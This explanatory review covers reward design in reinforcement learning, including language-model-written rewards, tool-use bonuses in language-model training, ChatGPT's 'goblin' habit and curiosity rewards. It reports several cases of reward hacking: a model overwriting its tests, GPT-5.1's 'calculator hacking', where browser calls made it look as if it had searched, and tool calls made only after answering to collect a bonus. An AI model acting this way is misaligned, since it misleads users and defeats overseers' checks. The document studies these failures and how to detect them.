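Some of the knowledge in a generated reward comes from the model's training data, though it is hard to say how much. Wang and colleagues could not determine whether their models had been trained on MiniGrid's code. One revised DoorKey reward gave the agent a bonus for reaching a column further to the right than any it had visited. This bonus works because MiniGrid places the goal on the right, just as the bonus for steps to the right worked in the corridor.

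The environment code shown to the model contains domain knowledge of its own. Ma and colleagues removed the human-written reward from the simulator code, but the humanoid's observation code still included variables called "potentials" and "prev_potentials". The program calculates the first as the negative distance to a target divided by the length of a time step. Subtracting the second from the first gives the robot's speed towards the target, which is close to the task metric. GPT-4 could therefore use a measure of progress that a programmer had already written.

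Ma and colleagues suggest that people are good at identifying relevant variables but less good at combining them into a reward. This fits their finding that Eureka improved on human-written rewards when it started from them. More information does not always help. When Wang and colleagues removed the text descriptions of events, success on KeyCorridor rose from 55% to 87%, though they ran each version only five times.

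People also put advice in task descriptions and prompts. Eureka's description of a task in which one robot hand passes an object to another states that the object must be thrown. For kitchen tasks, Müller and Kudenko told their model to compare the state of the target object first and, if that was the same, to compare the distance between the object and the gripper. A human designer could have written the same two criteria into a dense reward.

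People also wrote the metrics that Eureka used to choose the best reward functions. These metrics are often short. For opening a cabinet, the metric checks whether the door has moved past 0.39. For the humanoid, it measures distance gained.

### Does the metric still need an expert?

There is a fairly strong case that language models remove the need for reward experts when success is easy to measure. Checking that a cabinet is open takes much less knowledge than writing a reward that teaches a robot to open it. Eureka used the same general prompts for all its tasks, and Wang and colleagues' repaired rewards outperformed the human-written one on KeyCorridor. Automatic selection could also catch errors that people miss. A search that tested every candidate in every layout would probably have rejected most of the faulty rewards that Booth and colleagues' experts submitted.

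The counterargument is that the expert's judgment is still needed, but now to design the metric. Ma and colleagues' humanoid experiment supports this. The metric rewarded speed, so Eureka selected a fast runner. In a second version, a person watched the robot and described in ordinary language what to change. The resulting robot ran a little more slowly but with a steadier gait, and a large majority of 20 people preferred it. Searching more thoroughly for speed alone would not have found what they wanted. For driving, where designers disagree about how to weigh speed against safety, writing the metric may take most of the effort.

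Many later systems still depend on human choices of this kind. *EvoNav* (2026), which designs rewards for robots that move among people, gives its model the metrics and a simplified version of an existing reward. *LLM-Driven Automated Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Routing in LEO Satellite Networks* (2026) evaluates each trained policy with measures of network performance. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) divides a task into short subtasks to make rewards easier to write, but this does not determine what the whole task should achieve. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) assumes that no metric is available during the search, partly because defining success can be as hard as designing a reward.

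*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) describes LEARN-Opt, a system that tries to automate the metric too. Given a written description of the robot and its objective, language models write the rewards, create their own performance measures and use them to rank the trained agents. The researchers report results comparable to or better than Eureka's, although the average candidate failed and they needed several runs to find good ones.

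Having a language model write the metric as well as the reward saves the user that work, but the written objective then has to state everything the user wants. It also weakens the check on the reward. In Eureka, a human-written metric can be used to reject a reward based on a misreading of the task. If a model misreads the objective and writes both the reward and the metric, the same mistake can appear in both, and the agent that acts on the mistake will get the highest score.

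## Bonuses for tool use and tone in language-model training

Language models can write rewards for other agents, and they also learn from rewards themselves. Developers first train them to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to improve their answers. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe this second stage using the usual formal model. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and an episode is one complete answer. The model samples an answer, and then a program, another language model or a model of human preferences scores it. Normally only the last step earns a reward, and γ is usually 1, so a correct answer earns the same return whether it is long or short.

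DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, popularised a simple reward of this kind, based on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed the required format. Developers have since added rewards for length, style, readability, progress through the steps of a solution, and the use of tools such as search engines.

### Why a small bonus can count as much as a correct answer

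The experiments below all use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the algorithm converts each answer's reward r into an advantage,

A = (r − μ)/σ,

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards differ. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

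Suppose the model answers a question eight times, gets it right every time, and uses a tool in four of the answers. If only correctness earns a reward, all eight rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. With a bonus of 0.1 for using the tool, the mean reward μ is 1.05 and the standard deviation σ is 0.05. The four answers that use the tool have an advantage of +1, and the other four have −1. A bonus of 0.01 would give the same advantages.

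A group of four right and four wrong answers, with no bonus, also has advantages of +1 and −1. So when every answer in a group is right, using the tool can count as much as being right does in that mixed group. The bonus matters less when some answers are wrong. If four answers are right and two of those used the tool, those two have an advantage of about 1.09, compared with 0.90 for the two that were right without it. As the model improves, more of its groups contain only right answers, so the bonus has more influence.

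Potential-based shaping has no effect under this method. With γ = 1 and a potential of zero at the end, it adds the same total to every answer in the group, and subtracting the average removes it. A bonus can therefore influence this kind of training only if it favours some answers over others, so it could also change the best policy.

### Tool use that vanished or took over

Kim, Tan and Kim (2026) found in *Diversity Over Frequency* that a reward can strongly affect tool use. They trained Mini-o3, a model that can zoom in on part of an image before answering a question about it. The 1,200 training questions were about the three-dimensional layout of scenes in photographs, such as which object a person is facing. At the start of training, the model used the zoom tool in about 20% of its answers.

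The standard reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct. A second version added a bonus when the model answered correctly and had used the tool at least once. A third replaced the bonus with an exploration term that encouraged the model to vary its word choice whenever that variety fell below a target. The researchers also trained models that could not use the tool. The table shows the models' accuracy on the main test, 3DSRBench, and on CV-Bench-3D, a test of depth and distance.

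| Training | Final tool use | 3DSRBench | CV-Bench-3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-o3 before this training | about 20% | 54.5% | 77.6% |
| Standard reward | about 2% | 59.2% | 76.7% |
| Bonus for tool use | 100% | 59.9% | 74.5% |
| Exploration term | about 3% | 62.9% | 78.8% |
| Tool banned | 0% | 58.1% | – |
| Tool banned, with exploration term | 0% | 57.8% | – |

Under the standard reward, tool use almost disappeared while accuracy rose. Tool use also declined on a larger set of 6,000 questions, where the model had used the tool about 40% of the time at first. Kim and colleagues suspect that training favours direct answers because they take fewer steps. They had already tried to prevent this by adjusting how the algorithm weights long answers and by not counting answers that ran out of turns as failures.

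With the bonus, the model used the tool in every answer but gained only 0.7 points on the main test. That difference is too small to mean much, since the program's readings of the models' answers differed from those of human checkers on 4.4% of a sample. The model also scored 3.1 points lower than the original model on CV-Bench-3D, which suggests that the bonus may have harmed its more general skills.

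The algorithm also discards any group in which all the rewards are equal, so under the standard reward it ignores questions that the model always gets right. The bonus brings many of these questions back into training, where the rewards for each question differ only by whether the model used the tool. This may help explain why tool use rose to 100%.

A more elaborate bonus had much the same effect. It was meant to shrink as tool use on a question approached a target, and was combined with a penalty for too many tool calls in one answer. Tool use still rose to nearly 100% within 20 training steps, and accuracy improved only slightly.

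The bonus made the model zoom in more often but did not make it look at more of the picture. Partway through training, the model with the bonus was making about three times as many crops per question as the model trained on the standard reward, but its crops for the same question overlapped about as much. On a scale from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical crops, the average was 0.557 with the bonus and 0.554 under the standard reward. It was lower, at 0.494, with the exploration term. When asked whether a man was facing a dressing room or a baby, the model trained on the standard reward kept zooming in on the man, while the model with the exploration term also looked at the stroller.

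Kim and colleagues conclude that the tool helps the model learn even if the model later stops using it. The drop of 1.1 points when they banned the tool is weak evidence for this. The exploration results are more convincing, because the exploration term raised accuracy to 62.9% with the tool available but gave no improvement without it. Using the term for only the first 60 of about 100 training steps still gave 62.5%. The order was the same in a smaller experiment on medical images with several tools: 46.3% for the standard reward, 47.2% for the bonus and 48.8% for the exploration term.

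The designers meant the bonus as a guide, since cropping pictures isn't useful in itself. But they rewarded the model for using the tool, whether or not it learned anything by doing so, and they kept the bonus throughout training. This gave the model a lasting incentive to zoom in even when it could already answer the question.

### Calls that help and calls that harm

Total tool use also doesn't show whether each call helped. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, measured this by testing each saved version of a model twice, once with a zoom tool and once without. They counted a call as helpful if the model was wrong without the tool but right after using it, and as harmful if the reverse happened. They separately counted answers that changed when the tool was available but the model did not call it.

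The researchers trained two models on about 15,000 questions, rewarding only correct answers. Qwen2.5-VL had no earlier training with the zoom tool, while Qwen3-VL did. The researchers tested both models on six sets of questions at 21 points in training. Most of the improvement also appeared when the models had no tool. By their measure, changes in the tool's effect made up only 30% of the total change for Qwen2.5-VL and 22% for Qwen3-VL. On the tool-free tests, versions trained without the tool did about as well as those trained with it, scoring 64.4% and 63.6% respectively for Qwen2.5-VL, and 67.8% and 68.1% for Qwen3-VL.

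Training made the tool less harmful. Qwen3-VL made fewer tool calls that turned a correct answer into a wrong one. For Qwen2.5-VL, the harm fell mainly because simply having the tool's instructions in the prompt interfered less with its answers.

In a separate comparison, Ma and colleagues added a bonus of 0.1 when the model both called the tool and answered correctly. Qwen2.5-VL then called the tool much more often, whether or not it could answer the question without it. Helpful and harmful calls both increased, and the share of calls that corrected a wrong answer rose only modestly. The bonus changed little for Qwen3-VL, which already had an established pattern of tool use.

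The bonus can encourage tool calls that make answers less accurate. Suppose the model answers a certain kind of question correctly 90% of the time without the tool and 82% of the time with it. Without a bonus, it should answer directly. With the bonus, a direct answer earns 0.9 on average and an answer with a tool call earns 0.82 × 1.1, or 0.902. The model earns slightly more reward by using the tool, although it makes eight more mistakes per hundred questions.

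Requiring a correct answer for the bonus does not solve the problem of useless tool calls. It stops the model from collecting the bonus with a useless call and a wrong answer, but the model then collects it most reliably on questions it finds easy, where a call is least likely to help.

There was a reason to encourage more tool calls. Ma and colleagues examined questions that Qwen2.5-VL still got wrong after training with the standard reward. In a sample of 100 failures without a tool call, they judged that the model should have used the tool in 82. But among 99 failures with a call, they found that the model had zoomed in on the wrong place in 52 and had misread or misused a good crop in 37. In the other ten, the detail was hard to make out even after zooming. Rewarding the model for making a call cannot teach it where to look or how to use what it finds.

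### Learning the tools before the task

A designer who knows where the model should look can reward that directly. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026) did this in a separate first stage of training. Their model could zoom, rotate or flip an image, and draw points and lines on it. During that stage, it earned rewards only for using these tools accurately and following the required format. In the second stage, the researchers removed the tool rewards and rewarded correct answers and format. The tools were still available, but using them was optional.

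For zooming, the designers knew the region that contained the relevant object. The reward was

2TP/(2TP + 0.1FP + FN),

where TP is the part of the region inside the crop, FN is the part the crop missed, and FP is the extra area it included. A crop that contains the whole region but is four times as large scores 2/(2 + 0.3), or 0.87. A crop that covers exactly half the region and nothing else scores 1/(1 + 0.5), or 0.67. The formula reflects the designers' judgment that a loose crop does less harm than missing part of the object. When they penalised extra area as heavily as missed area, the model zoomed less and its accuracy on VisualProbe, a test of small details, fell from 46.3% to 42.9%.

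The table compares the two-stage method with simpler rewards. The tests covered documents the researchers had rotated or flipped, infographics they had shrunk, small details in VisualProbe, and details in very large images. All scores are out of 100.

| Reward | Rotated documents | Shrunk infographics | Small details | Large images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 50.2 | 50.9 | 28.4 | 83.8 |
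| Correct answers | 62.6 | 60.2 | 41.9 | 92.2 |
| Correct answers plus a tool bonus | 71.1 | 62.5 | 44.1 | 84.3 |
| Correct answers plus accurate tool use, together | 58.1 | 55.7 | 41.4 | 87.8 |
| Accurate tool use first, then correct answers | 77.3 | 71.0 | 46.5 | 91.2 |

The two-stage method did best on three of these tests, with a wide margin on the rotated documents, where turning the page upright clearly helps. On the large images, it did no better than training with a reward for correct answers alone. The extra stage also gave the model 200 more training steps, so part of the improvement may come from the additional training rather than from the order of the rewards.

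Models trained with both rewards at once did worse on all four tests than models rewarded only for correct answers. Dong and colleagues report that the models given both rewards often fell back on reasoning in text. With the plain tool bonus, the model often answered first and used the tools afterwards, which met the condition for the bonus but meant the tools could not affect the answer.

The first stage also had a loophole. The designers initially mixed rotated images with upright ones, and the model often named the original image as the correct one without properly checking the others. They fixed this by using only rotated or flipped images in that stage. In this comparison, the score on rotated documents rose from 67.1 to 79.4, and the average number of tool calls fell from 7.0 to 4.3.

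The designers used these rewards to guide the model in the first stage and removed them before the final one. Habits from the first stage could persist, but the model no longer had an incentive to make needless tool calls. The drawback is that the designers had to know the correct crop, rotation or line for each training image. They took some of this information from existing datasets and created the rest by rotating images themselves or drawing synthetic charts.

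The model used tools more often as the second stage went on, unlike Mini-o3 under the standard reward. The tasks may explain the difference, since sideways text is hard to read without turning it, while many questions about a scene can be answered without a closer look. The first stage may also have made tool calls useful enough that the model kept making them. Nobody has tested the two methods on the same tasks.

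### Grading a travel plan

When a task takes many tool calls, the designer can also reward partial success. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of doing this on TravelPlanner, a simulated travel agency. The model uses six search tools to find flights, hotels and other information, then writes an itinerary. The itinerary must pass commonsense checks, such as whether the hotels are real, and meet the user's hard constraints, such as a budget.

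For each of these two groups of requirements, the program records the fraction of checks passed and whether the plan passed all of them. It also records overall success, which requires passing everything. The researchers used these scores in four rewards:

- The dense reward adds all five scores.
- The semi-sparse reward adds the three all-or-nothing scores.
- The success-only reward is 1 for a perfect plan and 0 otherwise.
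- The curriculum starts with the dense reward and moves to the success-only reward during training.

A plan that passes 90% of the commonsense checks and meets every hard constraint scores 2.9 out of 5 under the dense reward, 1 out of 3 under the semi-sparse reward, and 0 under the success-only reward. The model receives all three rewards at the end of the episode, so "dense" here means that the reward distinguishes more degrees of success, not that it comes at every step.

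Wu and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model first learned to imitate 1,198 successful examples, averaging about nine tool calls each, and then trained with reinforcement learning on 1,000 invented travel requests. They tested the models on 1,000 other requests and on seven sets of factual questions that the models could answer by searching Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of perfect travel plans, followed by average accuracy on the factual questions.

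| Reward | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.9 / 11.5 | 12.2 / 30.7 | 19.7 / 41.9 |
| Dense | 33.1 / 24.3 | 47.0 / 31.6 | 62.8 / 36.7 |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1 / 25.6 | 48.2 / 34.2 | 58.9 / 42.9 |
| Success only | 33.8 / 21.8 | 46.6 / 31.6 | 60.9 / 38.7 |
| Curriculum | 34.9 / 16.9 | 49.9 / 35.0 | 57.0 / 41.1 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit from the curriculum, that the largest model does best with the dense reward, and that rewarding success alone is never the best choice. The figures support this only weakly. The success-only reward came second for both the smallest and the largest model. With 1,000 test requests, chance can easily produce a gap of one or two points, such as 33.8% versus 34.9%. The differences between the four rewards were also far smaller than the improvement each one produced.

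Rewarding success alone worked largely because the models already succeeded some of the time after the imitation stage. Before that stage, the two smaller models never produced a perfect plan in the test, and the largest did so about once in a thousand attempts. Afterwards, the smallest succeeded 6.9% of the time. If all requests were equally hard, about 44% of its groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success for the algorithm to reward, compared with about 83% for the largest model.

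The choice of training requests also mattered more than the choice of reward. The 3-billion-parameter model reached 49.9% after training with the curriculum on a mixture of easy, medium and hard requests, but 25.9% with the same reward on hard requests alone. Like partial rewards, easier requests give a model early successes to learn from, but they don't change what counts as success.

Compared with imitation alone, the largest model lost 5.2 points on the factual questions under the dense reward. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a reward so detailed that the model became too specialised in travel planning. But the model also lost 3.2 points under the success-only reward, which has the least detail, and gained one point under the semi-sparse reward. For the smallest model, the curriculum gave the best travel plans and the worst factual answers of the four rewards. Training does affect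 other tasks, but the effect does not increase steadily with the density of the reward.

### Do more terms mean more loopholes?

Yang and colleagues argue that dense rewards are easier to exploit because each added term is another possible loophole. A reward for reasoning steps, for example, might teach a model to add phrases that sound logical without reasoning any better. They see sparse rewards as harder to hack but acknowledge that a model can reach the right answer for the wrong reasons.

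Dong and colleagues' tool bonus supports this argument, since training would not have reinforced pointless calls after the answer if those calls had earned nothing. But a model can exploit the main reward too. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) gave a small model 3 points for code that passed its tests and 0.5 for code that compiled, and the model learned to overwrite the tests.

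The number of terms in a reward is a poor guide to how easily a model can exploit it. A model can exploit even a single test of success if it can pass the test without doing the task. TravelPlanner's dense reward has five terms, but they all come from the same checks as its success-only reward. If one of those checks missed an invented hotel, the model could exploit the mistake under any of the four rewards. A bonus for tool calls, by contrast, rewards something that the test of success does not measure.

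### ChatGPT's goblins

Designers add some rewards because they want the rewarded behaviour itself, rather than to help the model learn something else. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a reward used to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, which users could select. The personality was meant to be playful, enthusiastic about knowledge and not too serious. The reward also unintentionally favoured metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures, so ChatGPT began using them often.

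The first clear signs of the habit came in November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began checking for verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of creatures asked OpenAI to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, but the habit did not seem especially worrying at that point.

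The pattern became more obvious with GPT-5.4. The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average of other ChatGPT responses. The personality's instructions called for playful language, which explained part of the difference.

To find out whether training had also contributed, OpenAI compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with these words higher. This figure doesn't measure the size of the preference, but even a small preference can build up if it is applied repeatedly during training.

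OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but during training, mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. The same network generates the responses for every personality, so a change that makes "goblin" more likely in one can make it more likely in the others. Similarly, rewarding the travel-planning models for itineraries changed how well they answered factual questions.

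Developers can also spread a habit by reusing a model's answers as training data. OpenAI describes a loop in which the reward favours a playful style, some of the favoured answers mention creatures, and later models learn to imitate those answers. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the training data for GPT-5.5. Mentioning raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become a habit, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

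OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures, and filtered those mentions out of its training data. However, it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. Although users could never select the Nerdy personality in GPT-5.5, the model mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to suppress these mentions in Codex, its coding agent.

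The evidence that the reward caused the habit is strong, because the reward favoured the same words that became more common. It is less clear how much of the habit's spread came from the shared network and how much from the reused answers. GPT-5.5 does not resolve this, because its training began before OpenAI had corrected either the reward or the data. Training two otherwise identical models, one with mentions of the creatures filtered out of the reused answers, would help separate the two effects.

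The Nerdy reward was part of the objective because OpenAI wanted the playful style for its own sake, at least for users who had chosen it. A reward for correct answers would not have produced that style, and removing the Nerdy reward late in training, as Dong and colleagues did with their tool rewards, would have left nothing to maintain it. OpenAI needed to reward playfulness without favouring particular words, and to check that the style stayed within the chosen personality.

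The mistake was also hard to detect from scores. No test result had fallen sharply, and a single goblin could be charming.

### A browser used as a calculator

GPT-5.1 had another unexpected habit, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. The model used its browser tool to do calculations while behaving as if it had searched for information. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe this as a new form of reward hacking. The calculations may have been harmless, but a user could have believed the model had looked something up when it had not.

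The OpenAI researchers studied how to find such problems before a release. They took the beginnings of real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next response, and used an automated audit to look for bad behaviour. They applied the method to GPT-5.1 after its release and concluded that it would have revealed calculator hacking in advance.

Predicting how often it would happen was harder. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. This was their largest error for that model, and they attribute it mainly to differences between simulated and real conditions. The rates come from another model's judgments and cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic, leaving out business customers and conversations with attached files, among others. Even so, they show that the habit had not disappeared in a later model.

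Calculator hacking resembles what Dong and colleagues' model did when it answered first and used its tools afterwards. In both cases, a record of tool calls would make the model look more careful than it was, so a designer who counts calls would miss the problem. Checking only the final answer might also miss it.

Unlike the goblins, calculator hacking does not by itself show whether the reward behind it was a guide or part of the objective. A reward for browser use would be a guide if the designer cared only about accurate answers and expected searching to improve them. It would be part of the objective if the designer also wanted answers to rest on sources that the user could check. The designer could remove a guide once the model had learned to search, but would have to keep a reward that was part of the objective and would need a way to verify that the model had searched for something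 and used what it found.

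## Rewards found by search or by curiosity, and what they mean for autonomy

Most of the rewards described so far came from someone's idea of how to do the task. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) instead had a program test thousands of rewards and keep the one that produced the most successful agents. They modeled this search on evolution. Animals explore and play without trying to have descendants, but they probably find these activities rewarding because exploration and play helped their ancestors reproduce.

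### The optimal reward problem

The search needs an agent with a particular learning algorithm, a range of environments, a set of candidate rewards and a fitness function F, which scores everything the agent does in its lifetime. The optimal reward r* is the candidate with the highest expected fitness:

r* = argmax E[F(h)],

where argmax picks out the reward r that gives the largest value, and h is the agent's history as it learns from r in a randomly chosen environment.

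The agent never receives its fitness score. Because the score covers the whole lifetime, including early mistakes, a reward that lets the agent learn a decent policy quickly can lead to a higher score than one whose best policy takes too long to learn. The optimal reward may well change which policy is best, whereas Ng and colleagues looked for shaping rewards that leave the best policy unchanged.

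Singh and colleagues first tried this in Hungry Thirsty, the grid world that Booth and colleagues later used to study experts. In it, a thirsty agent cannot eat. Fitness was the number of steps the agent spent without hunger in a lifetime of 75,000 steps. The program tried 3,240 rewards.

| State | Fitness per step | Best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
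| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 0.5 |

Many rewards outperformed the best one that depended only on hunger, and all of them penalised thirst while the agent was hungry. The best penalty was 0.04, the difference between the first two rows. Much larger penalties kept the agent drinking when it should have been eating.

The penalty works because it gives the agent an early reason to drink. A drink prevents thirst for about ten steps and saves 0.04 on each, for a total gain of about 0.4. If only eating earned a reward, drinking would seem worthless until the agent had happened to drink, reach the food and eat, and the value of that success had spread back to the water. But an agent that stays at the water loses 0.01 per step. A participant in Booth and colleagues' study gave +0.3 for the same state, which made drinking forever the best policy.

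In the second experiment, the food was in two boxes. The agent had to open a closed box and eat on the very next step, before the food escaped. In one version, there was no food for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps, so the agent could not raise its fitness during that time. The best of about 54,000 reward functions still encouraged it to open boxes by penalizing a hungry agent less when a box had just been opened (−0.01) than at most other times (−0.05). The agent practised on empty boxes for half its life and ate at nearly its full rate as soon as food appeared. An agent with the best reward function based only on eating had to start learning when the food appeared.

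Psychologists call a motive intrinsic when people do something because they find it interesting or enjoyable in itself. Singh and colleagues consider the agent's box-opening an example, although the search selected it because it later helped the agent eat.

The search used far more experience than any single agent had. Testing 3,240 rewards for one lifetime each takes 243 million steps, and the researchers repeated this with different environments and learning settings. They also supplied some of the knowledge, since the search could reveal that thirst mattered only because they had let the reward depend on it.

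### Why limited agents benefit

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) argues that a reward different from the designer's own goal can produce better results by that goal, because it can compensate for the agent's limits. For example, a designer who wants an agent to eat might do better by rewarding something other than eating alone. An agent without limits would already get the best possible result from the designer's own reward.

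They tested this with a simulated bird that looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. Whenever it eats a worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead, and it may need to look eight steps ahead to foresee eating a worm. Besides the reward for eating, it could receive a bonus of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since it last took that action in that place. For each planning depth, a program searched for the best weights on the eating reward and the bonus.

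The bonus did not help a bird that planned zero steps ahead, because it acted at random whatever its reward, and a bird that planned eight steps ahead did not need it. At planning depths in between, the bonus helped a great deal, in some cases as much as planning two more steps ahead.

Other limits gave similar results. In one test, the bird could see the worm only when they were in the same cell, and could not remember which corridors it had checked. In another, called Dark Room, its location sensor could not distinguish two cells in the middle of the map. The table shows the percentage of steps on which the bird ate a worm. The last row shows results for an agent that remembers where it has looked in the first test, and for the best agent that avoids the dark room in the second.

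| Agent | Hidden worm | Dark Room |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.60% | 0.44% |
| Reward for eating only | 0.0009% | 1.38% |
| Best internal reward | 7.45% | 8.95% |
| Comparison agent | 11.53% | 9.03% |

In the hidden-worm test, a bird rewarded only for eating ate about two worms in 200,000 steps, while one acting at random ate about 1,200. The rewarded bird did worse because it planned with a faulty model of the world.

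The bonus for neglected actions is a guide, because the designer cares only about worms. Unlike most guides, it should be permanent. The worms keep moving and the bird never gains a memory, so it does best if it never stops exploring. If a designer removed the bonus after training, as Dong and colleagues did with their tool rewards, the bird would probably do badly again.

Sorg and colleagues wrote most of these worlds to expose a particular limit, so the size of the gains is a poor guide to other tasks. They also tried Acrobot, a standard test in which an agent swings a two-part arm upwards. Rewarding the height of the arm's tip also helped, except when the agent's value estimates were too coarse to use it. In a second paper, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (2010), the same three researchers adjusted the internal reward gradually while the agent learned, which avoids testing every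 candidate over a full lifetime.

### Curiosity and a screen full of noise

Designers can also write exploration bonuses by hand. A novelty bonus might be 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has visited a state. A prediction-error bonus grows with the error in the agent's prediction of what will happen next. Both ideas date from the early 1990s, and researchers often call them curiosity rewards.

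Curiosity gives the agent something to learn from before its first success, without revealing where the goal is. In a long corridor, cells further along have lower visit counts, so a novelty bonus rewards the agent for moving forward. The bonus fades as the agent revisits those cells.

A bonus for prediction error may never fade if the environment contains noise. Suppose a maze has a screen that shows the result of a fair coin toss at every step, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. The best forecast is 0.5, and its squared error is always 0.25. If the agent receives that error as a bonus, watching the screen forever is worth 25 at γ = 0.99, compared with 1 for reaching the goal. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Novelty bonuses can fail in the same way. A random black-and-white picture of 8 by 8 squares has about 18 quintillion possible versions, so nearly every picture would count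 as a new state.

Sorg and colleagues' Dark Room experiment used a measure of error that mostly avoids this. Their program averages recent signed errors, then squares the average. For a fair coin, the errors are +0.5 and −0.5 equally often, so they nearly cancel, and the result is about 0.013 rather than the 0.25 produced by squaring each error before averaging. Errors do not cancel if the forecast is consistently too high or too low.

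They let the search set the weight on such errors instead of assuming that the agent should seek them. The best reward had a weight of −0.963, so it penalised the bird for going where its model was wrong. It also gave a small positive weight, 0.047, to actions the bird had rarely tried. With these weights, the bird learned its way around and then took the long route past the dark room. When rewarded only for eating, it had kept entering the room and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other.

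Prediction errors can mean that the agent has more to learn, or that it is unable to learn something. Curiosity helps in the first case but wastes the agent's time in the second, as in Dark Room, where the bird could never learn to tell the two cells apart.

Generalized Reward Matching can stop curiosity from changing the best policy by subtracting each bonus again before the episode ends. Because of discounting, cancelling a bonus b after k steps requires a deduction of b/γᵏ. The bonuses not yet cancelled then act as a potential that depends on the agent's history and is zero when the episode ends, so the agent gains nothing overall by watching the screen.

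Long delays make the deductions impractical. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 0.3 requires a deduction of about 0.8 after 100 steps, but nearly 7,000 after 1,000 steps. The agent may also be slow to connect the deduction with the earlier bonus, so the noise could still distract it for much of its training.

### Potentials made from the agent's own estimates

At each stage of training, Adamczyk and colleagues, in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, set

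Φ(s) = η max Q(s, a),

where Q is the agent's current table or network of action values and η sets the strength of the shaping. The potential improves as the agent learns. If it converges, it settles at η/(1 + η) times the true value V*, so with η = 2 it ends up at two-thirds of V*.

They tested the method with DQN on 40 Atari games, training for 10 million steps with five runs per setting. Scores improved by more than 10% on 21 games and more than doubled on five of these. Shaping made the agent worse on six games. The median score rose from about 45% of human level to about 60%.

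These figures somewhat favour the method, because Adamczyk and colleagues chose the best of six positive values of η separately for each game. With only five runs per setting, some of those values will have come out best by luck. The settings also lie far outside the range in which they proved that learning converges, which ends at (1 − γ)/(1 + γ), or about 0.005 at γ = 0.99. The best overall results came at about η = 2.

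Some of the improvement may come from a higher effective learning rate rather than from guidance. Adamczyk and colleagues proved that, for a simple form of value learning, their shaping is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the reward by the same number. With η = 2, the agent would learn at three times the rate from rewards one third the size. The equivalence is not exact for DQN, but a comparison with an unshaped agent at a higher learning rate would help show what the potential contributes.

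In *Self-Supervised Online Reward Shaping in Sparse-Reward Environments*, Memarian, Goo and colleagues (2021) also had the agent learn its own reward for each step. Their program ranks the agent's past attempts by their sparse reward, then trains a network to reward each step in a way that reproduces the ranking. In tasks without randomness, a new reward that ranks all possible attempts in the same order as the sparse reward has the same best policies. The agents learned faster than ones trained on the sparse reward, and sometimes about as fast as ones trained on a hand-written dense reward.

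Neither method helps much before the first success. If an agent has never reached the goal, its value estimates contain no information about where the goal is, and all its failed attempts rank equally. Both methods help the agent make better use of its successes, and curiosity can help it find the first one, but in every case someone else still defines success.

### Is reward enough?

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) argue that maximising even a very simple reward could produce general intelligence. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To maximise this reward in the real world, it might have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help, invent tools and set up a company. They propose that intelligence in general "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". On this view, an agent develops these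 abilities because the world is difficult, so many different rewards would produce similar abilities.

Silver and colleagues' best evidence is AlphaZero. Earlier Go researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with separate objectives. AlphaZero learned all of them, and how to combine them, from a reward for winning. They make no promise about how quickly such learning would work in richer environments.

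Sorg and colleagues' work suggests that the Hungry Thirsty results are compatible with *Reward is enough*, even though small changes in the reward made a large difference in those experiments. The choice of internal reward should matter less as an agent becomes less limited. The Hungry Thirsty agents were simple and short-lived, while *Reward is enough* is about powerful agents in complex environments. Singh is an author of all three papers, and *Reward is enough* (2021) acknowledges in a footnote that an agent's internal reward may differ from the design goal it serves.

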